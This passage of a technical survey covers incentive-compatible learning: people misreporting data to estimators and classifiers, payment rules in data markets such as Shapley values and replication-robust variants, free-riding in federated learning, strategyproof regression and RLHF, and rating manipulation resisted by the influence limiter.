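| 13 | 10 | 18.75% | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 13 | 14 | 6.25% | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 14 | 18.75% | 14 | 9 |

The smoker's report matters only in the last row, where noise has pushed the two observations far enough apart for the variable to stay in the model. In that case an honest smoker gets 3 mg too much, while one who claims not to smoke gets 2 mg too little. Lying lowers the smoker's expected squared error from 3.39 to 2.45. Eliaz and Spiegler compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where a bidder should allow for the fact that the winner has often overestimated the item's value.

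If the statistician always kept the variable, lying would raise the smoker's expected squared error from 3 to 4. Dropping the variable is still reasonable, since it reduces the average error across smokers and non-smokers by 18% when both are honest.

The shape of the noise matters too. Let D be the estimated difference between the groups, β the true difference, and e₀ and e₁ the errors in the two observations. Whenever the variable survives,

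squared error if honest − squared error if lying = D × (e₀ + e₁ − β).

In the last row this is 5 × (−1 + 3 − 1) = 5, so lying is better. If the noise is symmetric around zero, e₀ + e₁ averages zero for any given D, which leaves −β times the average of D. On average, the estimated difference has the same sign as the true one, so the smoker cannot gain by lying. With one variable and equal samples from both groups, the curse therefore requires skewed noise.

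A larger sample does not necessarily remove the incentive to lie. Eliaz and Spiegler's formula implies that if the statistician keeps the 4 mg threshold, the smoker should still lie as the sample grows without limit. But with 20 observations per group, the variable stays in the model in fewer than one sample in a million, so the lie almost never changes the dose.

### Several variables, and estimators that avoid the curse

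With more than one variable, variable selection can reward lying even without noise. *On incentive-compatible estimators* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2022) shows that dropping several variables can cause a large combined error, which a person can offset by lying about a variable that remains.

Suppose three traits change the ideal dose by +4.1, −3.9 and −3.9 mg, and someone with none of them needs 10 mg. The statistician measures these effects exactly, using equal numbers of people with each combination of traits, but drops any effect smaller than 4 mg, which leaves only the first trait. Among people without that trait, each of the other two traits occurs in half, so their average ideal dose is 6.1 mg. A person with none of the traits gets 6.1 mg if honest and 10.2 mg if they claim to have the first one.

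The same paper applies this reasoning to users who delete cookies to hide which websites they have visited. Suppose each of 20 sites a user visits raises the user's ideal value by 1, but the model's estimate of each effect averages 0.8. The average user in the sample has visited 10 sites, so the model's baseline is too high by 10 × 0.2 = 2. A user who has visited one site has an ideal value of 1 but gets 2.8 on average. Deleting the cookie lowers that to 2, which is closer to the ideal. In this version of the paper's model, deleting cookies helps only users who have relatively few.

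People have no reason to lie if they believe that at most one variable matters, or if their beliefs about each effect are independent and symmetric around zero. Some estimators make honesty optimal whatever people believe. Ordinary least squares, which keeps every variable, does so when the sample contains equal numbers of each type of person. So does ridge regression, which shrinks estimates without dropping variables.

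Unequal sample sizes can make lying worthwhile even under least squares. With one smoker and 100 non-smokers in the dosing example, the smoker's dose has an expected squared error of 3 if they report honestly. If they claim not to smoke, their dose is 1 mg too low on average but much less noisy, which reduces the error to 1.03.

The lasso, a popular method that shrinks estimates and drops variables, can also remove the incentive to misreport in large samples. In *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning* (2021), Caner and Eliaz prove that it does so if its penalty stays above a certain threshold. A smaller penalty may keep irrelevant variables in the model, which gives people a reason to report zero for them. The penalties that statisticians usually choose for accurate estimation may therefore be too small to ensure honest reporting. The published version, Caner and Eliaz's *Should Humans Lie to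 Machines?* (2024), extends the result to a class of nonlinear models.

These papers show when lying would help, but they don't show that people actually lie. A patient would need to know a good deal about the likely effects and the noise to gain from lying, and could do more good by telling the statistician what they know. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest reading the results as advice about what would benefit a user. They add that firms could sell such advice, much as search-engine optimisers do.

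### Leaving out unfavourable features

An applicant for a loan or a college place wants to be accepted. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of US college applicants who take both the SAT and the ACT and report only the better result. The college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one test. If everyone had taken both, it could reject anyone who left out a score, so the problem arises only because some scores are missing for innocent reasons.

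A common way to handle a missing value is to fill in the average. Suppose test scores run from 0 to 100, the average on each test is 60, and a college accepts applicants whose two scores average at least 65. An applicant with 80 and 40 averages 60 and is rejected. If they leave out the 40, the college fills in 60, their average rises to 70, and they are accepted. Under this rule, any applicant can raise their average by omitting a below-average score.

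Another method trains a separate model for each combination of available features. Applicants can then choose their model by choosing which features to report, and the method admits too many of them.

A classifier, a model that answers yes or no, is truthful in this setting if leaving out features can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. This constraint can hurt honest applicants. In one example, SAT and ACT scores are each high or low, and the college would ideally accept applicants who took only the ACT and scored high. But a truthful classifier that accepts them must also accept applicants with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, because they could hide the SAT score. The most accurate truthful classifier in the example rejects both groups.

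Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier amounts to a set of rules, and accepts any applicant who satisfies at least one of them. Each rule uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks any of those features. For instance, a college could accept anyone with a high SAT score, or with moderately good scores on both the SAT and a second test.

The revelation principle applies here, unlike in Roughgarden and Schrijvers's forecasting problem. So when applicants behave strategically, the college can consider only truthful classifiers without doing worse.

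The paper proposes three algorithms:

- MINCUT considers every combination of feature values in the data and finds the most accurate set of decisions that gives nobody a reason to withhold. It is optimal if the college knows the true distribution of applicants, but can fit noise when there are many possible combinations.
- Hill-climbing trains one classifier for each of several sets of features. It repeatedly retrains each one on the people whom all the others reject, until accuracy stops improving.
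- Incentive-compatible logistic regression (IC-LR) makes all feature values and their coefficients non-negative and counts a missing value as zero. Leaving something out therefore cannot raise an applicant's score. For a feature that counts against applicants, such as debt, the designer can add a reversed copy or divide the values into categories.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on credit data from four countries. They balanced each data set so that guessing would be right half the time, removed 20% of the feature values at random, and simulated applicants who withheld feature values whenever doing so would help them. The table shows accuracy using all the features, with numerical values divided into categories. The hill-climbing version first selects four features.

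| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in typical values, honest applicants | 80.9% | 65.9% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Filling in typical values, strategic applicants | 72.3% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| IC-LR | 80.5% | 65.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |
| Hill-climbing | 79.4% | 63.2% | 69.4% | 64.9% |
| MINCUT | 53.4% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |

Withholding made the standard method useless on the Polish and Taiwanese data. IC-LR avoided this and scored only 0.4 to 3 percentage points below the standard method under honest reporting. MINCUT did poorly with so many features, but with only four it was within about two points of IC-LR in every country.

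Filling in missing values did not always reward applicants for leaving them out. In the tests with four features and no categories, the standard method did as well as hill-climbing on the Australian and Polish data, even with strategic applicants, because the filled-in values in those datasets tended to count against them.

The experiment gives a pessimistic estimate of the harm because every simulated applicant knew the classifier and responded to it perfectly. Real applicants often have to guess how a lender will treat a missing value, but lenders cannot rely on that, especially where the criteria are public.

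### Choosing what a data set reveals

When a source's motives are known, a learner can discount what the source provides. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who holds private training data and decides what to release before the learner fits its model. The learner cannot verify the data, but it has information about how the user's interests differ from its own. For example, a borrower may want a more generous scoring rule than the lender does, or a shopping site may want to favour its own products.

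In the simplest case, the user's data imply a model parameter w, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The learner is most accurate with w, but the user wants it to use w + b. If the learner accepted every report as accurate, the user would release data that implied w + b. If the learner then subtracted b to correct for this, the user would exaggerate further, so only vague reports can remain credible.

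With b = 0.1, the user reveals only whether w is above or below 0.3. The learner responds with the average of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A user with w = 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between the two. Users with a lower w prefer 0.15 and those with a higher w prefer 0.65, so no user has a reason to name the wrong range.

When b = 0.02, the user can reveal which of five ranges contains w. The boundaries between the ranges are 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. The ranges get wider towards the top because the user is always tempted to claim a higher value. If b is 0.25 or more, the learner does best to ignore the data. The reasoning follows a 1982 model of strategic communication by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel.

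This vagueness also hurts the user. With b = 0.1, the user's average squared error is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if the learner could verify the data and used w exactly. On average, the user would therefore be better off if they could prove that the data were complete and genuine.

When a model has several parameters, the two sides may disagree about only part of it. If a borrower wants the weights on income and credit score to both be higher by the same amount, the borrower has no reason to misrepresent the difference between them. Aryal and colleagues show that the user can reveal the parts they agree on exactly and be vague only about the rest, if the two parts are statistically independent.

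The experiments tested this strategy with two types of model on four data sets, using a learner that ignores the user's data as the baseline. When the conflict of interest was varied, the strategy increased the user's average utility in all eight combinations of model and data set, but in seven of them the variation across trials was larger than the average gain. Random noise in training made the results more mixed, and on census data the strategy did worse than the baseline. Because the baseline ignores the user's data, these comparisons provide little evidence on whether strategic release is better than full disclosure.

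### Fitting a model to people's opinions

The values that a model learns to predict can also come from people with a stake in its predictions. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) describes how the fashion retailer Zara predicted demand partly from its store managers' requests. The managers' pay depended on their own stores' sales. Researchers who worked on the system believed that managers often asked for more than they needed when they expected a popular item to run short.

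The simplest case is choosing a single number, such as the temperature of a shared office. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) uses this example to explain why the median prevents manipulation. Suppose five people want 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 degrees. The mean is 21, but the person who wants 24 can raise it to 24 by asking for 39. The median is also 21, and asking for 39 does not change it. That person can move the median only by asking for less than 21, which would make the room colder.

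The mean minimises total squared error, under which a report has more influence the further it is from the fitted value. The median minimises total absolute error, under which only the direction of the difference matters, so exaggerating in the same direction has no effect. Dekel and colleagues prove that this resistance to misreporting extends to many kinds of fitted function if each person cares about the prediction at only one point. In that case, no group can coordinate its lies so that some members gain and none lose.

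Absolute loss had the opposite effect on Roughgarden and Schrijvers's experts. Those experts wanted a low error against an outcome they could not influence, whereas the people here want the fitted value to be close to their own.

The protection fails if one person supplies several values. Suppose a learner fits a single number, the median, to two experts' labels. One expert's honest labels are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the other reports 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Six of the ten labels are 0, so the median is 0. If the first expert reports five ones, the median becomes 1, which reduces the total error on that expert's honest labels from 3 to 2. Dekel and colleagues show that payments can make honesty approximately optimal in such cases.

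Regression rules that make honesty optimal, called strategyproof rules, lose some accuracy. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2020) proved that, in the worst case, any such rule has at least twice the squared error of least squares. The best previous guarantee allowed n times the error of least squares, where n is the number of people. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that the best possible factor is d + 1, where d is the number of coefficients in the model. Their rule minimises absolute errors, but gives more weight to people whose features let their reports move the fit more. The weights depend only on public information, so nobody can change them by lying.

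Randomisation can reduce the cost further. To choose a single number, the learner can toss a coin and use either the mean or the report of one person picked at random. If one of n people shifts their report by an amount s, they can gain at most s/n when the learner uses the mean. When it uses a random report, they have a 1/n chance of being picked and losing s. The two effects cancel at best, so a person who wants to minimise their expected absolute error cannot gain by lying. The generalised version has these worst-case factors:

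| Coefficients | Without randomisation | With randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |

If people instead want to minimise their expected squared error, randomisation does not improve the worst case. The loss of accuracy may be much smaller on ordinary data than in the worst case. For example, when just over half the people want 0 and the rest want 1, the median's squared error is about twice the mean's. When opinions are symmetric around the middle, the median and mean are nearly the same. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2015 laboratory study in which people misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof rule.

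Human annotators can have similar reasons to misstate their preferences when they help train a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that a single strategic annotator can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible average satisfaction. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which says that such a method must either follow one annotator's preferences or choose between two fixed options. Under stronger assumptions about which outputs the model can produce, they get better results by estimating each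 annotator's preferences separately and taking the median on each dimension. The incentive to lie then shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons.

### What changes when the model is refitted

A learner that collects feedback repeatedly can also adjust how much it trusts each annotator. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast their setting, where the model is fitted once, with work by Hao and Duan, whose algorithm is designed to identify the most accurate annotator over time and reweights annotators to encourage honesty. An annotator who lies to steer the current model then risks losing influence over later ones. This incentive, like the reputational incentives of forecasters, exists only if the learner adapts.

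Refitting also changes the incentive to withhold features. Krishnaswamy and colleagues assume the training data are honest and leave online learning to future work. But a lender that retrains its model will use data from applicants who were responding to the previous model.

Suppose applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the lender replaces a missing score with the average of the reported ones. At first it fills in 50, so everyone below 50 withholds their score. The average reported score is then 75, and after the next refit everyone below 75 withholds. With each refit, the lender overestimates the missing scores by more on average.

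If the lender instead learns how people with missing scores perform, refitting reduces withholding. Suppose 20% of applicants have no score for innocent reasons and would have averaged 50. When everyone else below 50 withholds, the people with missing scores average about 33, so the lender fills in 33 after the next refit. Applicants between 33 and 50 now do better by reporting their scores. With further refits, the filled-in score settles at about 31. Applicants below that level still withhold, because the lender gives them the same score as people who never had one.

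## Does paying for data by how much it improves predictions stop withholding?

Paying sources for how much their data improve predictions gives them a reason to share data, but not always all of it. How much they share depends on how the learner divides credit between sources with overlapping data, and on whether it can detect when one source is using two names.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley payments

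The simplest measure of a seller's contribution is its leave-one-out value, which is the accuracy of a model fitted to everyone's data minus the accuracy of a model fitted without that seller's data. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the improvement in accuracy from adding a seller's data when sellers are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

Suppose two sellers hold identical features that are jointly worth 1. Removing either seller changes nothing, so leave-one-out pays both nothing. If one withdraws, the other receives 1. The sellers therefore gain by agreeing that one will stay out and share the other's payment. The Shapley value pays each seller their average contribution over both orders of arrival. The first to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each receives 1/2. Together they receive 1 whether or not one withdraws, so the agreement gains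 them nothing.

| Two sellers' data | One alone is worth | Both are worth | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Partly overlapping | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Useful only together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, where the data are complements like those that made waiting profitable in prediction markets, leave-one-out payments would total 2 for data worth 1. Shapley payments always add up to the total value, but calculating them exactly for 20 sellers requires fitting about a million models, one for each combination of sellers. Markets therefore usually average over a random sample of the orders in which sellers' data could be added.

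### A marketplace for data

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, designed a market around these payments. In their example, shops sell data on foot traffic, and logistics companies want to forecast demand for stock. A company can't tell in advance which shops' data will help, but it knows what better forecasts are worth to it. Each time a buyer arrives:

1. The market sets a price for accuracy.
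2. The buyer submits its prediction problem and a bid for each unit of improvement.
3. If the bid is below the price, the market adds noise to the data, and more noise the lower the bid. It then fits a model and gives the buyer the predictions, but never the data.
4. The buyer pays according to the improvement, and the market divides the payment among the sellers.
5. The market updates its price for the next buyer.

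A buyer who bids b pays b × G(b) minus the area under G from 0 to b, where G(z) is the improvement that a buyer gets by bidding z. Suppose the price is $100 per percentage point of accuracy, clean data improve accuracy by one point, and a buyer who bids less than the price gets a proportional share of that improvement, such as 60% for a bid of $60. If a point is worth $60 to a buyer and it bids that amount, it pays $18 for an improvement worth $36. It gains $18, compared with $16 if it bids $40 and $10 if it bids $100.

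The market sets the price by running multiplicative weights with candidate prices in place of experts. After each bid, it calculates the revenue each price would have earned and raises the weights of those that would have earned most. In the example, a bid of $60 would have brought in $20 at a price of $40, $30 at $60 and $18 at $100, so the weight on $60 rises most. With N buyers, the average revenue shortfall from the best fixed price shrinks roughly as √(ln N / N).

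This guarantee assumes that each buyer visits only once. A company that returned every week could bid low to bring later prices down, like the advertisers in Amin and colleagues' model. Agarwal and colleagues also let sellers decide only how many copies of their data to submit, so their model doesn't address whether sellers would leave data out.

### Regression markets for wind power

Wind farms can improve their forecasts by using one another's measurements, because the weather that reaches one farm often reaches another soon afterwards. But the farms may be competitors and unwilling to share for free. *Regression Markets and Application to Energy Forecasting* (Pinson, Han and Kazempour, 2021) proposes a market in which a buyer posts a regression problem and states how much it would pay per unit of reduction in its loss. The platform divides the payment among the data providers by Shapley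 value.

The online version re-estimates the model whenever new data arrive. Each hour, the platform

1. uses the latest outcome to score the previous forecast, and pays sellers for their contribution to it
2. updates the model's coefficients, giving less weight to older data
3. updates each seller's average contribution in the same way, and makes a second payment based on the fit to past data
4. issues the next forecast.

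A seller that sends no data for an hour earns nothing for that hour's forecast, while one that starts sending worse data loses part of its income at once and the rest gradually. With the settings in the case study, the weight on past performance takes about 138 hours to fall by half.

Pinson and colleagues tested the market on nine wind farms in South Carolina, using realistic simulated output for 2007 to 2013. In the first test, they fitted the models once on 10,000 hours of data, then forecast one hour ahead for another 10,000 hours. The first farm paid about $10,900 for data over both periods, which reduced its squared loss in the forecasting period from 3.09% to 2.53%. Its most useful supplier received $2,859 and its least useful $462. Buying data improved all nine farms' forecasts, by between 8% and 22%.

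The online test covered all seven years and used a loss that penalises overproduction and underproduction differently. The farm with the most valuable data earned about $200,000, or $3.26 per data point. These amounts depend on assumptions about what buyers would pay. The sellers in the test always supplied honest data, so the test shows that sharing has value but not that the payments would induce sellers to share. *Bayesian Regression Markets* (2023) applies a similar design to simulated solar output in six countries.

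Pinson and colleagues prove that a seller can't expect to gain by adding noise to a feature, apart from errors due to limited data. Their proof considers one feature at a time, though, and a seller with several can still gain by withholding one. Suppose seller A has an accurate wind gauge, worth 1 by itself. Electrical interference makes seller B's gauge useless by itself, but A also has a record of that interference. Subtracting it would make B's readings as good as A's. If A sells only its gauge readings, it receives 1. If it also sells the record, the Shapley values are 2/3 for A's gauge, 1/6 for the record and 1/6 for B's gauge. A's total falls to 5/6, so it earns more by withholding the record.

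The platform can prevent this by calculating one Shapley value per seller instead of one per feature. A seller's payment is then an average of differences between the model's accuracy with all of that seller's data and its accuracy with none of it. Withholding data can only lower the accuracy with the seller's data, provided that extra data never make the model worse. But the platform must know which features belong to the same seller.

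### Copying data under a second name

The two sellers with identical features each receive a Shapley value of 1/2. If one submits a copy under a second name, the platform counts three identical features and pays 1/3 for each, so the copier receives 2/3. With four extra copies, it would receive 5/6. The buyer's predictions do not improve, and the copier's gain comes entirely from the honest seller's share.

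Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers can't both pay out everything it collects and make copying unprofitable. Three identical features might come from three sellers, or from two sellers, one of whom has copied their own. If the market pays 1/3 for each feature in the first case, it must pay the same in the second, so the seller who copied gets 2/3.

They therefore give up full payment. Their rule multiplies each feature's Shapley value by exp(−λ × its total similarity to all other features), where the similarity between two features runs from 0 to 1. If λ is ln 2, each identical feature halves the payment. The table compares this rule with the Banzhaf value, which averages a seller's contribution over all combinations of other sellers, counting each combination equally. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) discusses the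 Banzhaf value as another way to discourage copying.

| Rule | Each seller, no copying | Copier, after one copy | Honest seller, after one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Similarity discount, λ = ln 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Similarity discount, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The discount also penalises honest sellers whose data happen to be similar. In the table, they lose at least half of what their data are worth even when nobody copies. If eight neighbouring wind farms have data with a similarity of 0.8 to one another and λ = ln 2, each keeps only about 2% of its Shapley value, so it has little reason to join. Agarwal and colleagues see a benefit in the penalty because it encourages sellers to provide information that nobody else has.

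In *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023), Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson object to the underpayment and point out that the discount doesn't stop spiteful copying. When λ is ln 2, a copier loses a third of its income, but its rival loses two-thirds. A seller that competes with its rival elsewhere might accept that loss. An earlier design, in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), resists copying but requires every seller to have its own prediction problem.

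Falconer and colleagues change how the platform scores a model when some features are missing, a step required to calculate a Shapley value. The usual method fills in a missing feature with values that are likely given the available features, so a copy earns credit for what it reveals about the original, even if the model never uses the copy. They instead draw the missing values from the feature's overall distribution, ignoring the available features, so a feature earns credit only through its own coefficient in the model. Given enough data, a regression assigns a coefficient of zero to a noisy copy of a feature it already has, so the copy earns nothing and nobody else's payment changes.

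They tested this on the South Carolina wind data, after removing two farms whose data largely duplicated the buyer's. The remaining sellers' data reduced the buyer's loss by 10.6% in fitting and 13.3% in forecasting. When one seller submitted four extra copies, it earned more than any other seller under the usual method but gained nothing under the new one.

The proof requires each copy to contain some noise that the original does not. If a copy is exact, the regression can't distinguish it from the original, and equal treatment again gives the copier 2/3. The new method can also underpay honest sellers. If two farms record the same wind and one has a slightly noisier instrument, that farm's readings look like a noisy copy. With enough data, their coefficient falls to zero and the farm earns nothing, even though its readings could replace the other farm's almost perfectly.

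### Paying for accuracy instead of contribution

Contribution payments create a different problem when sources sell forecasts. Suppose a learner averages two forecasters' reports equally and pays each forecaster for how much its report reduces squared loss. If one forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 and its rival reports 0.5, it maximizes its expected payment by reporting 0.9, which brings the average to 0.7.

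The market in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) therefore pays forecasters for their own accuracy relative to the others', using the same kind of formula as the event lotteries. Forecasters can skip rounds, but they receive nothing for a round they skip, and it counts as a score of zero in the long-term average that determines part of their later pay.

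In one simulation, three forecasters share £100 per round, and 70% of it depends on long-term scores. A forecaster with a long-term score of 0.95 who skips one round loses about £33 immediately and about £22 more in total over the next few thousand rounds. This is a strong incentive to take part, but the incentive to be accurate is much weaker, since the best forecaster earned only about £0.90 per round more than an equal share.

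Because the shares are nearly equal, a forecaster can earn more by registering twice here too. If one of three equally good forecasters did so, it would receive half the money instead of a third. Vitali and Pinson exclude false identities and collusion from their guarantees. Their simulations removed forecasts at random, so they didn't test whether the penalty affects a forecaster's decision to skip a forecast.

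Predico, a Belgian platform through which the grid operator Elia buys forecasts of renewable power, combines both types of payment. Under its *Participation Rulebook*, half the prize money depends on forecasters' ranks and half on their contributions to the combined forecast. First place receives 40% of the ranking money and second place 27%, so a forecaster who took both under two names would receive 67%. The rules allow only one account per person or organisation and prohibit duplicate submissions. Carstens and Andrade (2026) report in *Collaborative forecasting platform results after one year of operation* that the platform's point forecasts for offshore wind and solar were 6–8% more accurate than existing operational forecasts. The comparison does not separate the effect of the payments from the benefit of combining several forecasts.

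### Charging players for their effect on a forecast

The same with-and-without comparison can also be used to set a charge. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* studies markets in which buyers report the next day's electricity demand, and a second market corrects any shortage on the day. In data from three European countries, the volume sold a day ahead was persistently below actual consumption, especially in the evening and overnight. The paper attributes this gap to "prosumers", who buy electricity in the first market and sell their own generation in the second. By understating their demand, they help create a shortage that raises the price of what they sell.

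The gain from understating demand shrinks for ordinary consumers as the market grows, roughly halving each time the number of participants quadruples. But for prosumers, the gain never falls below a positive amount that depends on how much of the second market's generation they own.

For each player, the market operator uses past reports and total consumption to make two forecasts of the next day's imbalance, one with the player's report and one without. It scores both forecasts with a strictly proper rule and charges the player according to the difference. It can't score the reports directly because it doesn't have reliable figures for individual consumption.

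A typical honest player pays very little because their leave-one-out value is near zero, which was a problem for sellers with identical data. An honest player with unusual demand pays more, and a stronger penalty for lying increases this cost. The paper derives a penalty that balances deterring lies against limiting what honest players pay. It proves that in a large market both the remaining gain from lying and the cost to honest players approach zero. Its test on real market data infers what players would have to own for their past reports to make sense, then calculates how the charge would change their incentives. There is not yet evidence from a market of how players would respond to the charge.

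### Pooling data without money

Hospitals or companies that want the same model may prefer to pool data without paying one another. Each then has a reason to let the others collect the data. Suppose four hospitals want to estimate the same average. With n observations, the expected squared error is 100/n, and each observation costs 0.01 in the same units. A hospital working alone would collect 100 observations, for an error of 1 and a cost of 1. If all four shared everything, the best plan would be to collect 50 each, which would halve both the error and each hospital's cost.

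But if three hospitals collect 50 observations each, the fourth does better to collect none. Its error plus cost is then 0.67, compared with 1 if it also collected 50. In equilibrium the four collect only 100 observations in total, no more than one would have collected alone. If one hospital has slightly lower costs than the rest, it collects everything and the others collect nothing. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) call this catastrophic free-riding in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*.

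Their remedy is to give each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how much data the participant contributed. A hospital that contributes up to 100 observations gets a model no better than its own data would produce. Each observation beyond that improves the model by just enough to cover the cost of collecting it, until the hospital receives the full pooled model. In the example, each hospital then collects about 187 observations, and the error falls to 0.13. The rule maximises the amount of data rather than the participants' welfare, and each hospital's error and cost still add up to about 2, as they would if it worked alone.

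A rule that only counts observations also encourages participants to invent data. A hospital could submit made-up numbers, receive the pooled data in return and ignore its own entries. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) therefore proposes a mechanism that compares each participant's data with everyone else's. The larger the difference, the more noise the mechanism adds to some of the data it gives that participant. Invented numbers would pass this check only if they were close to the true average, which the participant can't know without collecting data.

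Collecting a reasonable amount of data and reporting it honestly is then an equilibrium, and the participants' combined error and cost are at most twice the lowest possible total. For four hospitals, this bound is no better than what they would achieve alone. For 100 hospitals, the bound averages 0.4 per hospital, compared with 2 for a hospital working alone.

### Future work as a reward for good data

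A learner that uses the same sources repeatedly can reward good data by giving those sources more jobs. *A Bandit Framework for Strategic Regression*, by Liu and Chen, considers workers who label data for a regression model. More effort makes a label less noisy, but the learner never sees the correct answer. It pays a fixed amount per label, slightly more than the target level of effort costs the worker, so a worker profits from every job and wants to be chosen again.

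To judge a worker, the learner fits a model to everyone else's labels and measures how far the worker's labels are from the model's predictions. A larger average squared distance means a lower score. The learner estimates each worker's score optimistically, as UCB does, and in each round hires every worker whose estimate is close to the highest. Hiring only the top worker would discourage equally good workers who happened to be slightly behind.

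If the others make the intended effort, a worker who does noticeably less falls behind and loses most of its future jobs. Liu and Chen prove that making the intended effort is an approximate equilibrium, in which a worker can gain at most order √(ln T / T) per round by deviating over T rounds. The same fixed payment would give workers no reason to make an effort in a one-off purchase, so the incentive here comes entirely from the learner adapting who gets future jobs.

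However, the workers may also all be lazy together. Since the learner compares them only with one another, equally careless workers all keep getting jobs. To prevent this, the learner sometimes withholds a job at random when several workers qualify, but always gives the job to a worker who is the only one to qualify. If the others are lazy, a worker can then get more jobs by trying a little harder.

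When workers differ in ability, as in the labour markets that Esmaeili and colleagues study, the best worker only has to match the second-best. The learner must therefore pay enough for the second-best worker to compete. The best worker can produce equally good labels with less effort and keeps the difference.

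## What if a source cares about the prediction itself?

Proper losses and truthful updates such as the Weighted-Score Update (WSU) assume that a source cares only about its score or its share of influence. A source that also cares what the learner predicts may lie even if this lowers its score or influence. The threat of losing influence deters such a source only if it wants to use that influence later.

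Suppose a shop predicts whether a customer will like a product by averaging raters' reports, weighted by their shares. One rater sells the product and believes that the customer will like it with probability b. The shop deducts c dollars from the seller's pay per unit of squared loss, and raising the shop's prediction from 0 to 1 would be worth v dollars to the seller. If the seller's share is π, its expected payoff from reporting p is

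vπp − c(p − b)² + terms that don't depend on p.

The seller's best report is b + vπ/(2c), up to a maximum of 1, so the seller exaggerates more when the shop trusts it with a larger share, π. With b = 0.2, c = $10 and v = $20, the seller reports 0.3 if it has a 10% share and 1 if it has an 80% share.

In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study a trader who wants only to raise the predicted probability of an event and doesn't care about losing money. In equilibrium, this trader pretends to have received one of the most favourable signals, chosen at random. Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far traders can move the price.

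### Building influence and spending it

A source can gain influence by reporting accurately on matters it doesn't care about. Suppose ten raters, including the seller, each start with a 10% share, and the shop updates the shares using WSU with η = 0.5. On each of 36 products made by other companies, the seller has a squared loss of 0.05, while the other nine raters report 0.5 and have a loss of 0.25. The seller's share rises to 80%.

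The seller then lists seven poor products of its own, each with a 20% chance of pleasing the customer. The other raters report 0.2 and the seller reports 1. If the customer dislikes all seven, the figures are as follows:

| Seller's own product | Seller's share before | Shop's prediction | Seller's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.84 | 72% |
| Third | 62% | 0.70 | 51% |
| Fifth | 39% | 0.51 | 28% |
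| Seventh | 18% | 0.34 | 11% |

With its original 10% share, the seller could have raised the first prediction to only 0.28. WSU penalises every lie, but the seller still has more influence after seven lies than it started with.

The problem is hard to see in the shop's total squared loss. The seller's accurate reports reduced that loss by about 3.4 and its lies added only about 2.4, so the shop predicted better overall with the seller than without it. But the lies caused errors on the products where the seller profited from errors.

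### Cheap new identities

An attacker who can open new accounts doesn't need to build a reputation. If every new account starts with a weight of 1 and there are ten honest raters, a seller who opens 90 accounts immediately has 90% of the influence. The seller can also abandon any account whose weight has fallen below 1 and open another, so no penalty can leave the seller with less influence than a newcomer.

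These attacks are a common concern for recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what others will like. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* found that nearest-neighbour methods, which rely on the ratings of similar users and are widely used commercially, are highly susceptible to manipulation. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami mention a side market where people could pay for high ratings of their articles on the news site Digg.

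One defence is to look for accounts that behave suspiciously, but attackers can adapt, which *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes as a cat-and-mouse game. The alternative is to limit what any account can do, whatever its owner's motives.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami introduced such an algorithm, the influence limiter, in 2007. It makes predictions for one target user, whose own later ratings serve as the outcomes. Each rater has a reputation R, which starts at a small number c/n. With losses between 0 and 1, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

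1. When a rating arrives, the system calculates what it would predict if it fully trusted the rating.
2. It moves the current prediction only part of the way there. The fraction is R, or 1 if R is larger.
3. Once the target user has rated the item, the system changes R by that fraction times the amount by which the fully trusted prediction would have reduced or increased the loss.

A rater can never lose more than its current reputation on a rating, so R cannot become negative. Over all items, a rater can therefore do at most c/n more harm than good. An attacker with up to n accounts can do at most c in net damage, no matter how few of the raters are honest.

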